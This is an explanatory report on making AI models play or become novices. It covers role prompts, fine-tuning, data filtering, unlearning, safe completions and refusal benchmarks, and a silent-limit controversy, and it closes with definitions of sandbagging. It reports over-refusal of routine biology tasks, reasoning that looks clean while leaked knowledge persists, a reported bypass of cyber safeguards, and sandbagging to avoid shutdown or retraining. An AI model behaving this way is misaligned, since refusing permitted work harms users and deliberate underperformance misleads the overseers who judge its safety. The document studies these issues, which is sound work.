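They scored forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

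Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for questions about business but only 33% for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

Human forecasters did almost equally well on both sets of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions neither could have read about.

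Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Their forecasts were still too good, even though nearly all of the written reasoning looked clean, with no mention of anything after the cutoff. Models trained to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning but a larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067 for the others. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the instruction had worked.

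The nine models are no longer the strongest available, and Zhang's results suggest that newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the proprietary models in Zhang's scenes had to withhold one fact that the instructions marked as hidden, while a forecasting model has to ignore everything it has read about an event, including any influence of that reading on what seems likely.

### Training on real students' answers

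Besides asking a model to act as a novice, researchers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on what real students wrote. This usually improves the imitation, but the size of the improvement varies widely.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school pupils. At each point in a conversation, it compared what the simulated pupil wrote with what the real pupil had written. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on the records of many students, then made a separate version for each of 60 individuals. *SMART* trains a model to match an ability parameter.

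| Source | Measure | Instruction only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Same type of remark as the real pupil | 50–58% | 66–68% |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Same error, when the real pupil made one | 1–3% | 5–8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same chess move as the real player | 23% | 52% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same answer to a multiple-choice mathematics question | 61% | 64% |
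| *SMART* | Correlation between requested ability and score, reading | 0.02–0.04 | 0.73–0.77 |

The chess result is impressive because players at the same level often choose different moves. The trained versions also beat Maia2, a program that was built to predict human moves at a given rating and matched 45% of them. In mathematics, training added less than three percentage points to what GPT-5.4 achieved from a description of the student.

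Training was much less successful at reproducing particular mistakes. In the tutoring conversations, even the best simulated pupil made the real pupil's error only about one time in twelve. Even a good simulation wouldn't come close to 100%, because the same child might make a different mistake on another day. Still, a model can learn when pupils tend to ask for help or offer an answer without learning what they misunderstand. *TeachLM* (2025) is limited as evidence in a similar way. It found that fine-tuning on student data brought the statistics of simulated conversations closer to those of real ones, but these statistics are a poor guide to what a student knows.

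*SMART*'s correlation of 0.73–0.77 means that simulated students assigned a higher ability generally scored higher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers gave 0.45–0.52, so the extra training on ability mattered. In programming, the correlation rose from about zero with instructions alone to 0.56–0.59. But the models had only one or three billion parameters, and a stronger model might follow instructions about ability better without training. A correlation also shows only that the simulated students are in the right order, so they could all be too good or too bad. Some of their answers just repeated the passage they were supposed to discuss.

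Do and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on artificial examples they wrote, in which pupils changed their answers only when the feedback was relevant. This raised the score for selective correction by up to 0.56. A model can therefore learn to hold on to a misconception, at least in the kind of exchange it trained on.

Yang and colleagues also count it as a success that their simulated chess players switched to the recommended move 91% of the time after a tutor guided them. In one position, the tutor only asked leading questions, and the simulated player still found the best move, a queen check that the real player had missed. The same behavior would be a failure for a novice ceiling, which shouldn't rise when a user teaches the model.

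### Do weaker models make better beginners?

A less capable model might play a beginner more convincingly if the problem is that capable models know too much. *Take Out Your Calculators* found some support for this. The study had ten models simulate classes of American pupils answering 631 mathematics questions, then compared the share of simulated pupils who got each question right with the real share. Gemma-2-27B, which solved 74% of the questions when answering as well as it could, reached a correlation of 0.78 with the real results for twelfth grade. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% but reached only 0.51. Combining the three best models raised the correlation to 0.82.

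But weakness in mathematics can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3-8B solved 81% of the questions, fewer than Gemma-3-27B, yet its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44, while Gemma-3-27B's were above 0.70 in every grade. Much of the pattern may come from something particular to the Gemma models. Even when the simulated classes found the same questions hard as real pupils did, they were poor at reproducing the pupils' wrong answers. Their most common mistake matched the real pupils' on 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% expected by chance.

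Results from other experiments are mixed on whether greater capability makes a model worse at acting as a novice. In the reading test, more capable models scored further above the children than less capable models from the same companies. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues replayed, more capable models generally stuck to their profiles better, though telling one of them to reason harder made it slightly worse in longer exchanges. The instructions may explain the difference. "A typical 10-11 year old" leaves the model to infer what the child can't do, while a detailed profile gives it limits to follow, and more capable models are usually better at following detailed instructions.

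A weak model that struggles with fractions when asked to play a novice would struggle anyway, so it isn't acting. Such a model may be useful for predicting how hard an exam is, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model to be a novice in one subject and an expert in the rest.

### What an instruction can and can't do

Instructions alone can make a model disclaim knowledge, adopt a beginner's manner and do somewhat worse. The effect ranges from a loss of a few points on a children's reading test to almost complete success at keeping one marked fact out of a conversation. Instructions seem to work best when they identify exactly what the character doesn't know, but nobody could list in a prompt everything a novice doesn't know about a whole subject such as biology.

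Even a model that imitated a novice perfectly would still have its expert knowledge, so the imitation wouldn't be a novice ceiling. The methods that worked most reliably in the reading test and the role-play scenes removed information from the model's input. A developer can't remove knowledge the model gained in training this way, because that knowledge is stored in its parameters.

None of these experiments used a hazardous domain, so the results might not carry over to one. Other researchers have told models to do badly on hazardous questions, but they did so to study sandbagging. If heavily covered subjects are the hardest to suppress, as Li and colleagues suspect for news, then specialised laboratory knowledge might be easier to suppress than primary-school reading. But such knowledge builds on ordinary biology and chemistry, which the model would still need for its other work.

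## Can a model be made to lack expert knowledge?

A developer who wants a real limit on a model's ability has to keep expert knowledge out of the model or remove it. Researchers have tested two methods, data filtering and unlearning. Anthropic has tried a third for cyberattack skills, leaving out training on them. These projects show how well a model performs after someone makes it worse at one subject.

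### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed public tests of data filtering, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text without most of the documents about hazardous biology. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

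To find these documents, the researchers had a language model collect 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text.

They then tested the models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the four-option test that other researchers used with Qwen3.5. Its questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but aren't dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version that scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options.

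| Test | Ordinary data | Strictly filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Filtering brought the score down to chance when the models couldn't compare answer options. When they could, the filtered model still beat chance by a little over half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some of that margin probably comes from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

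The ordinary model wasn't an expert to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full biology test, and they say their models can't compete with others of the same size. Their study also covered only text, one hazardous subject, and models without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They warn that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

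They state another limitation, which matters more for a novice ceiling. They didn't try to define which knowledge is acceptable and instead used the test score as their target. Because a lower score was always better, they had no reason to stop at the level of a first-year student.

### Sorting by subject and sorting by level

A first-year student has read the easy part of a subject, but the strict filter removed easy and hard text alike because it looked only for terms such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". It could easily have removed an introductory page about vaccines along with the research papers. On a test set that mixed scientific papers with web text, the filter flagged 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were really about hazardous biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses these figures to argue that good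 labels are hard to get for such large amounts of text.

Better labels would help somewhat. In another version, a small trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many of them. The model's general-knowledge score then nearly matched the ordinary model's (44.8%), and its scores on hazardous biology stayed low, at 34.0% and 26.8%. But the classifier also sorted documents by subject. *LittleLearner* instead chose text by school level, which is much closer to how a beginner's reading differs from an expert's.

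Filtering also affects only what a model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a human novice would have passed too. The result shows that a filtered model can still read, but not whether it reads like a specialist such as Wineburg's medievalist, who needed only the documents.

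O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false beliefs. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training text. They hoped this would make the models' ignorance last longer, but it worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the scattered errors never formed a coherent set of beliefs. A beginner's errors are often coherent, like those of a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The experiment therefore shows that adding random mistakes to research papers is a poor way to teach a model a beginner's misconceptions, but leaves open whether a model could learn them another way.

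### What does a filtered model say?

Multiple-choice scores don't show how a filtered model answers in its own words. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, filtering individual words and parts of words as well as whole documents. Their largest models have 1.8 billion parameters.

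Those models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine didn't fall noticeably, and word-level filtering lowered their biology scores only slightly. Rathi and Radford also worked out that an ordinary model could learn to predict medical text equally well with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power they had used to train the filtered model. In that sense, the filtered model was very early in learning medicine and seems a lot like a novice.

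Its answers to common health questions don't sound like a novice's, though. One began with the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Another gave a red eye as one of the causes of a red eye. A third was fluent but listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Most adults with no medical training would blame cold weather or not drinking enough. The filter had apparently removed this everyday knowledge along with textbook knowledge.

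A language model rated the filtered model's answers about a tenth as correct as those of an unfiltered model of the same size. Small models often write badly, but since both models were the same size, that can't explain most of the effect.

The filtered models also seem to have lost some of the categories that organise the subject. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers distinguished medical text from other text almost as well with a filtered model as with an ordinary one, but with a filtered model they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Physics novices do sort problems into categories, such as springs and ramps, but these differ from the categories experts use. Nobody has tested whether a filtered model has a beginner's categories or just blurred ones.

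### Unlearning and removable parts

Filtering means training a new model from the start, which is very expensive for a large one. Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Researchers typically train the model to get worse on text about the unwanted subject while staying the same on text about other subjects. One widely used method pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes hazardous text.

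Removing only expert knowledge is difficult because the same parameters hold both kinds of knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* compared nine unlearning methods, and one brought Qwen3.5 down to 25.0% on hazardous biology. The model's general-knowledge score also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, so it had unlearned almost everything. Several other methods did little damage but left the biology score above 75%.

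The researchers' own method relies on the design of Qwen3.5, in which each layer contains 256 small networks and a router chooses eight of them to process each piece of text. The researchers added eight new networks to every layer, trained the model to send hazardous text to them, and then deleted those networks. A developer could keep the full version for approved users and release the version without the extra networks.

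Deletion alone brought the score on hazardous biology to 62.9%. The researchers then applied a light round of ordinary unlearning, which brought it to 32.4%. The same round of unlearning without the deletion gave 41.6%. Putting the deleted networks back raised the final model's score to 80.8%, so they held much of what it lacked.

The researchers also removed knowledge of computer attacks from a separate copy of the model. The table shows how each copy's scores changed on the hazardous subject, on related subjects in the general-knowledge test, and on the rest of that test.

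| Knowledge removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Hazardous biology | 83.2% | 32.4% |
| Biology | Biology and health subjects | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Biology | All other subjects | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| Computer attack | Hazardous computer security | 57.6% | 28.2% |
| Computer attack | Computer science subjects | 81.8% | 58.5% |
| Computer attack | All other subjects | 82.5% | 81.4% |

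The biology copy's drop of about five points in overall general knowledge therefore hides a much larger loss in subjects closely related to the hazardous one. A developer who wanted a model to be an expert programmer but a novice at attacking computers would worry about the 23-point drop in computer science. But those subjects make up only about 3% of the questions, and none of the tests involved writing software, so it's unclear how much worse the model would be at programming.

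Unlearning without deletion spared the neighbouring subjects but produced an even stranger profile. Another model, Intern-S2, scored 33.3% on hazardous biology and 85.8% on biology and health. It's hard to imagine a person who knows that much biology and medicine but does little better than guessing on the hazardous part. The researchers conclude that this kind of unlearning suppresses the model's answers on the test while leaving the related knowledge in place. A low score can't show whether a model still has hidden knowledge of the hazardous subject itself.

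Because people can sometimes restore removed knowledge, a score measured straight after removal may not last.

### Is 32% a novice's score?

Nobody appears to have published a human novice's score on the hazardous biology test. Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't include the test among its eight sets of tasks. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives a baseline of 60% for human experts but doesn't specify whether that figure is for biology or for the whole test, which also covers other subjects.

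If experts score about 60% on the biology questions, Qwen3.5 started well above them and finished far below. A first-year student would presumably score between 25% and 60%, which is too wide a range to be very useful as a target.

A person who knew no biology but always chose the longest answer would score about 46%, while the altered model scored 32.4%. The model may therefore do worse than many real beginners, especially those who are good at taking tests.

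Some unlearning methods that looked less successful may therefore have come closer to novice level. Two of them left Qwen3.5 at 44.1% and 47.8% on hazardous biology, and the first did not change its overall general-knowledge score. The researchers ranked these methods below their own method because they wanted the lowest hazardous-biology score. Without data from human novices, nobody can say which of the three results is closest to a first-year student's.

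### Leaving out training on computer attack

After a model has learned from general text, companies often train it on particular kinds of task, and they can choose to leave some out. Anthropic has made such choices about cyberattacks, but it has published few details.

The company's experiment with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skill during training doesn't seem to have produced anything like a beginner. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had improved overall but that its cyber ability was similar to that of the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already found flaws in the web browser Firefox. If Mowshowitz is right, the experiment may have kept the model's cyber skill from growing along with its other skills, without removing it.

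Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks and any skill it has probably comes from general improvements. The company compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, and with the stronger Claude Mythos 5, with its usual safeguards turned off.

In one test, the models looked for unknown flaws in open-source software and tried to turn them into working attacks. In another, they started from known crashes in Firefox and tried to build an attack against part of the browser running without its usual protections. A third test simulated operations with many steps.

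| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found a flaw | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% of attempts | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete attacks | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Operations with many steps: completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 and twice as often as Opus 4.8, but it was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into complete attacks. A plausible explanation is that finding mistakes in code is a normal part of programming, so a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws. Building an attack takes more specialised skill. Anthropic treats searching source code for flaws as ordinary software work and lets every user of Opus 5 do it.

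We can't tell from these scores how much the training choice mattered, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways. A fairer test would compare Opus 5 with a version of the same model trained on cyberattack tasks.

The gap also disappeared in some tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. An early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks, and it completed the attack on one of them, a company network, in eight of ten attempts. The simulations had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. Even so, the institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it was inside, which is well beyond what most people would call beginner level.

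### Why removal misses novice level

If a physicist forgot everything she knew about springs, she would fail the easiest question about them in a first-year exam but still solve very hard problems about pulleys. Her average in mechanics might fall by only a few points, while her score on springs would be close to guessing. Models' scores after unlearning look much like this, because the researchers chose what to remove by subject and tried to remove as much of it as they could.

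Erasing what she knew about springs would probably also make her worse at problems about pendulums and vibrating strings, which use many of the same ideas. Biology and medicine share even more ideas, which may be why Qwen3.5 lost 20 points on ordinary biology and health subjects.

But the physicist would still be good at physics. Like the physicist with random gaps, she could work out much of what she had lost, especially if the exam gave her a formula to start from. Opus 5 may have done something similar with software flaws, since it had plenty of general programming skill and nobody had removed what it had learned about security.

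A first-year student has nearly the opposite profile. She can answer the easy questions about springs, pulleys and pendulums, gets most of the hard questions on all three topics wrong, and doesn't improve much when the exam gives her a formula.

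## How does a novice target differ from refusal?

A model with only a beginner's knowledge of springs will usually still try to answer a hard question about them. A model that refuses might be able to answer the question well, but it tells the user that it won't. Developers also use two responses between these, a partial answer that leaves out the risky details and an answer from a weaker model.

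### Four answers to one question

Suppose a developer treated school mechanics as a hazardous domain. A user asks how far a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre will compress if a 2-kilogram weight falls onto it from 1 metre above. An expert would use conservation of energy, Mg(X + d) = ½kd², where X is the drop height and d is the compression. With g rounded to 10, this becomes 20(1 + d) = 500d², so d is about 22 centimetres.

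| Response | What the user sees | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model won't help with springs | That there is a restriction, and that they need another source |
| Partial but safe answer | An explanation that the spring has to absorb the energy of the fall, without any numbers | The principle, and usually that the model is holding back the details |
| Open fallback | An answer from a weaker model, with a notice | Whatever the weaker model can work out, and that a stronger model exists |
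| Novice-quality answer | "2 centimetres", with working | A wrong number |

The 2 centimetres comes from Mg/k, the formula that one of Chi and colleagues' novices reached by setting two forces equal. The result is too small by a factor of eleven, but the user would see no sign of the error in the working.

The first three responses work only if the system recognises that the question is about mechanics. If the user asked about a parcel landing on a mattress, the system might miss the connection and give a full expert answer. A model with a novice ceiling would have no expert answer, however the user worded the question. But a developer can switch off a refusal for a physics teacher, while a novice-level model would give the teacher the same 2-centimetre answer it gives everyone else.

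### Safe completions

OpenAI calls the partial answer a safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give such answers. Its earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want, so users could easily mislead them, even by accident. In one example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. It refused the one that began with a question about how to light the material, but fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

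Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only high-level guidance, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During training, a grading model gives each answer a score for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

If spring calculations were off limits, a full solution might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the energy principle, with a suggestion to ask a teacher, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. These scores are invented. A confident but wrong answer of "2 centimetres" should earn very little if the grader notices the mistake. The method therefore discourages novice-quality answers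 as well as dangerous ones.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safety improved mainly on requests with an unclear purpose.

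Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Human reviewers didn't use that scale, so their judgments are better evidence. They found the safe-completion version of the smaller model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%.

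On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two smaller models were about equally safe, and the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful. The grader rated the potential for harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* describes a growing body of research also aimed at replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

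In the spring example, a safe completion is nearly the opposite of a novice's answer, although the two may look alike because both lack expert detail. The novice gives numbers but misses the principle, and the principle is all that the safe completion gives. Since beginners tend to miss the principle, a high-level answer could teach them quite a lot. The model also still has the full solution, and a mistake in judging what is safe could release it.

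### Refusing too much and too little

Two benchmarks from July 2026 measure how well current models decide which biology requests to refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote for SecureBio.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
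| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates among 52 models ranged from under 10% to almost 100% on the prompts in the first two sets. No model with downloadable weights refused as many as half of these prompts. Every model answered at least 75% of the harmless prompts, and many answered all of them.

Most of the harmless prompts that cautious models refused were close to dangerous subjects. Marshall and colleagues describe this part of the benchmark as asking for benign, high-level or commonly known information about risky topics. That is close to what a first-year student knows, so when these models refuse too much, they tend to withhold knowledge that a novice-level model is supposed to keep.

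Unlike real ignorance, refusals can also change without any change in what a model knows. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts rose by almost 30% because Google added a filter outside the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that some models refused biology questions when they had access to software tools but answered them without the tools.

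Over-refusal looks worse on BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine research tasks adapted from published work and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many of the combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

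The two benchmarks probably disagree because BioTIER uses direct questions, while BioSecBench-Refusal has the model carry out research tasks, whose harmless and harmful versions can look alike. Models may be improving at this. In a later test, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 had the best balance of any model it had tried. *RefusalBench* (2026), another biology benchmark, calls it an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly get in the way of legitimate research.

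Neither benchmark would be a good test of a novice-level model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used BioTIER to test a model called Beam, counts an answer as a refusal if it gives only general background instead of the requested information. A beginner who doesn't know the details would often answer that way, but one who guessed at them would count as complying even if every guess was wrong.

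### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect restricted requests. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers. Users saw a notice showing which model had replied. Developers whose software connected directly to Fable 5 had the request blocked and were given a reason, but they could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

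Anthropic called falling back to another model "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and its test results give that some support. In a test of programming and computer tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of attempts. It still scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own, so people whose requests fell back were still using a model far better than a novice.

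The launch post didn't mention a fourth restriction, on help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic described it only in the 319-page system card, in a passage it has since replaced. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would, without notifying the user, limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

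Anthropic said it limited Fable 5 because the model might speed up other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using the model to build competing models, but Anthropic expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the ban. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research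 while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Some of these critics would have objected even to a visible limit on AI research, but others cared more about the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects article on the release, Lambert found the open filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. Lambert described the hidden limit as the damaging part.

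Anthropic had backed down by 11 June. It apologised, telling WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card the same day. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more harmless requests blocked as a result.

The US government then imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. This separate dispute took the models offline until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

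### The case for and against silence

Anthropic's main argument for a silent limit was that people can probe a visible one. If a notice appears every time a safeguard triggers, someone trying to get past it learns something from each attempt, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to be safe. In the statement Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives.

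Later events fit this argument. Anthropic designed its visible cyber safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. Its biology safeguards were broad enough at launch to catch questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

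*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that silence probably makes a limit harder to get around, but asks why Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous. One reader argued that a government would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen a full-strength answer would have nothing to compare them with.

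The main argument against weakening answers silently is that legitimate users also have nothing to compare an answer with. If Fable 5 gave a researcher a poor answer about training a model, the researcher couldn't tell whether the problem was hard, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Users can complain about a visible block they think is wrong, and the essay argues that such complaints have helped Anthropic improve its classifiers. With a silent limit, users wouldn't know there was a false positive to report, and the developer could widen the limit without anyone outside noticing.

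The 0.03% estimate understates the problem for the people closest to it. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the limit could have touched up to 30% of their requests. The true share may have been much lower, since some of them might be very heavy users. But researchers had no way to know whether they were affected, so the distrust spread well beyond the weakened answers. The essay's author reports that friends in AI safety research were extremely hesitant to use the model at all.

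I would give the argument against silence more weight for a product that millions of people rely on.

 Anthropic came to the same view within two days, and it accepted more false positives in exchange for letting users see the limit.

### Would real ignorance be more honest?

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a model that lacks the knowledge. If it answers "2 centimetres" because it doesn't know a better answer, it is giving its best effort. Under the silent limit, Fable 5 could have given better answers than it did, and its users had good reason to assume that it was doing its best.

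A developer can also be honest about a model's ignorance with less risk if the ignorance is real. Anthropic worried that a visible limit would help people find a way past it, but a developer could announce that a model has only a beginner's knowledge of mechanics without giving away much if the rest had really been removed. If unlearning had only suppressed the model's answers, the model might tell users that it doesn't know something when, more accurately, it can't currently retrieve it.

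The user still can't tell a weak answer from a good one unless the model or the developer points out the weakness. Real novices don't reliably point out the weaknesses in their own answers. The student who set the two forces equal didn't know he was missing anything, so a model that copied him faithfully wouldn't warn the user. A general notice from the developer would help, but users may not read it, or may not realise that their question about a garden gate is a question about mechanics.

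Making a model really ignorant also doesn't address the complaint that one company decides what everyone else may use AI for. If Anthropic had released a model that had never learned how to train language models, and kept a fully trained one for its own research, Howard could have made much the same objection, though he would have had no reason to call it sabotage.

### When a beginner is confidently wrong

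The novice-quality answer is more dangerous than a refusal if the user wants the spring to stop a falling gate before it hits someone's foot. A refusal leaves them without a number, so they have to ask someone else. The answer of 2 centimetres might persuade them to buy a spring that can compress by only 5 centimetres, when the gate needs 22.

Asking the model again may not reveal the problem. Novices' mistakes are often consistent, so the user could get 2 centimetres every time and trust it more. People rarely ask a first-year student to check a safety calculation, but someone who has just watched a model write excellent software has little reason to suspect that it is no better than a novice at problems about springs.

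Strong models already have a version of this fault. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. According to Anthropic, the only way to tell was to work them out again independently. Unlike chemists, most beginners can't do that. A model with less knowledge would presumably guess more often, and its users would be no better at catching the errors.

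In biology and chemistry, many of the people at risk would have no connection to weapons and might be asking which cleaning products are safe to mix or what a lab result means. Before the August update, Fable 5 could send a question about a lab result to a weaker model, but that model was still highly capable and the user saw a notice. A novice-level model would answer with a first-year student's knowledge of medicine. A wrong answer might hinder someone trying to build a weapon, but it could just as easily cause an accident that injures their neighbours.

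Someone who knows little doesn't have to be confident. Many first-year students would respond to the spring question by saying they haven't covered it yet. A specification that gives only a score or an ability parameter doesn't distinguish that student from one who answers "2 centimetres", since both get the question wrong, even though the first student's answer is much safer for someone standing under the gate.

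## How does a novice target differ from sandbagging?

Suppose two models answer "2 centimetres" when the correct answer is 22, one because it doesn't know the right method and the other even though it could work out the answer. The person marking the test can't tell them apart, but the second model may be sandbagging. In chess, a sandbagger is a strong player who loses rated games on purpose to qualify for prizes meant for weaker players. AI sandbagging matters because developers and governments use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* compares it to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions only during official tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

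A developer with a novice target also wants low scores in a hazardous subject. Whether that is sandbagging depends partly on how sandbagging is defined.

### What counts as sandbagging?

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* gives the most detailed definition of sandbagging, which is "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". A model underperforms if it does significantly worse than the best performance current elicitation methods could get from it. The underperformance is strategic if the model or its developer expects to benefit. The definition covers only tests of what a model can do, so a deliberately poor answer to an ordinary user doesn't count.

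Most other definitions also require intent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming". *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) calls it a form of "strategic deception" that helps a model avoid shutdown or retraining, and proposes a statistical test for telling it from a real lack of ability. But OpenAI's broader definition, which covers any significant difference between performance on evaluations and under real conditions, doesn't mention intent.

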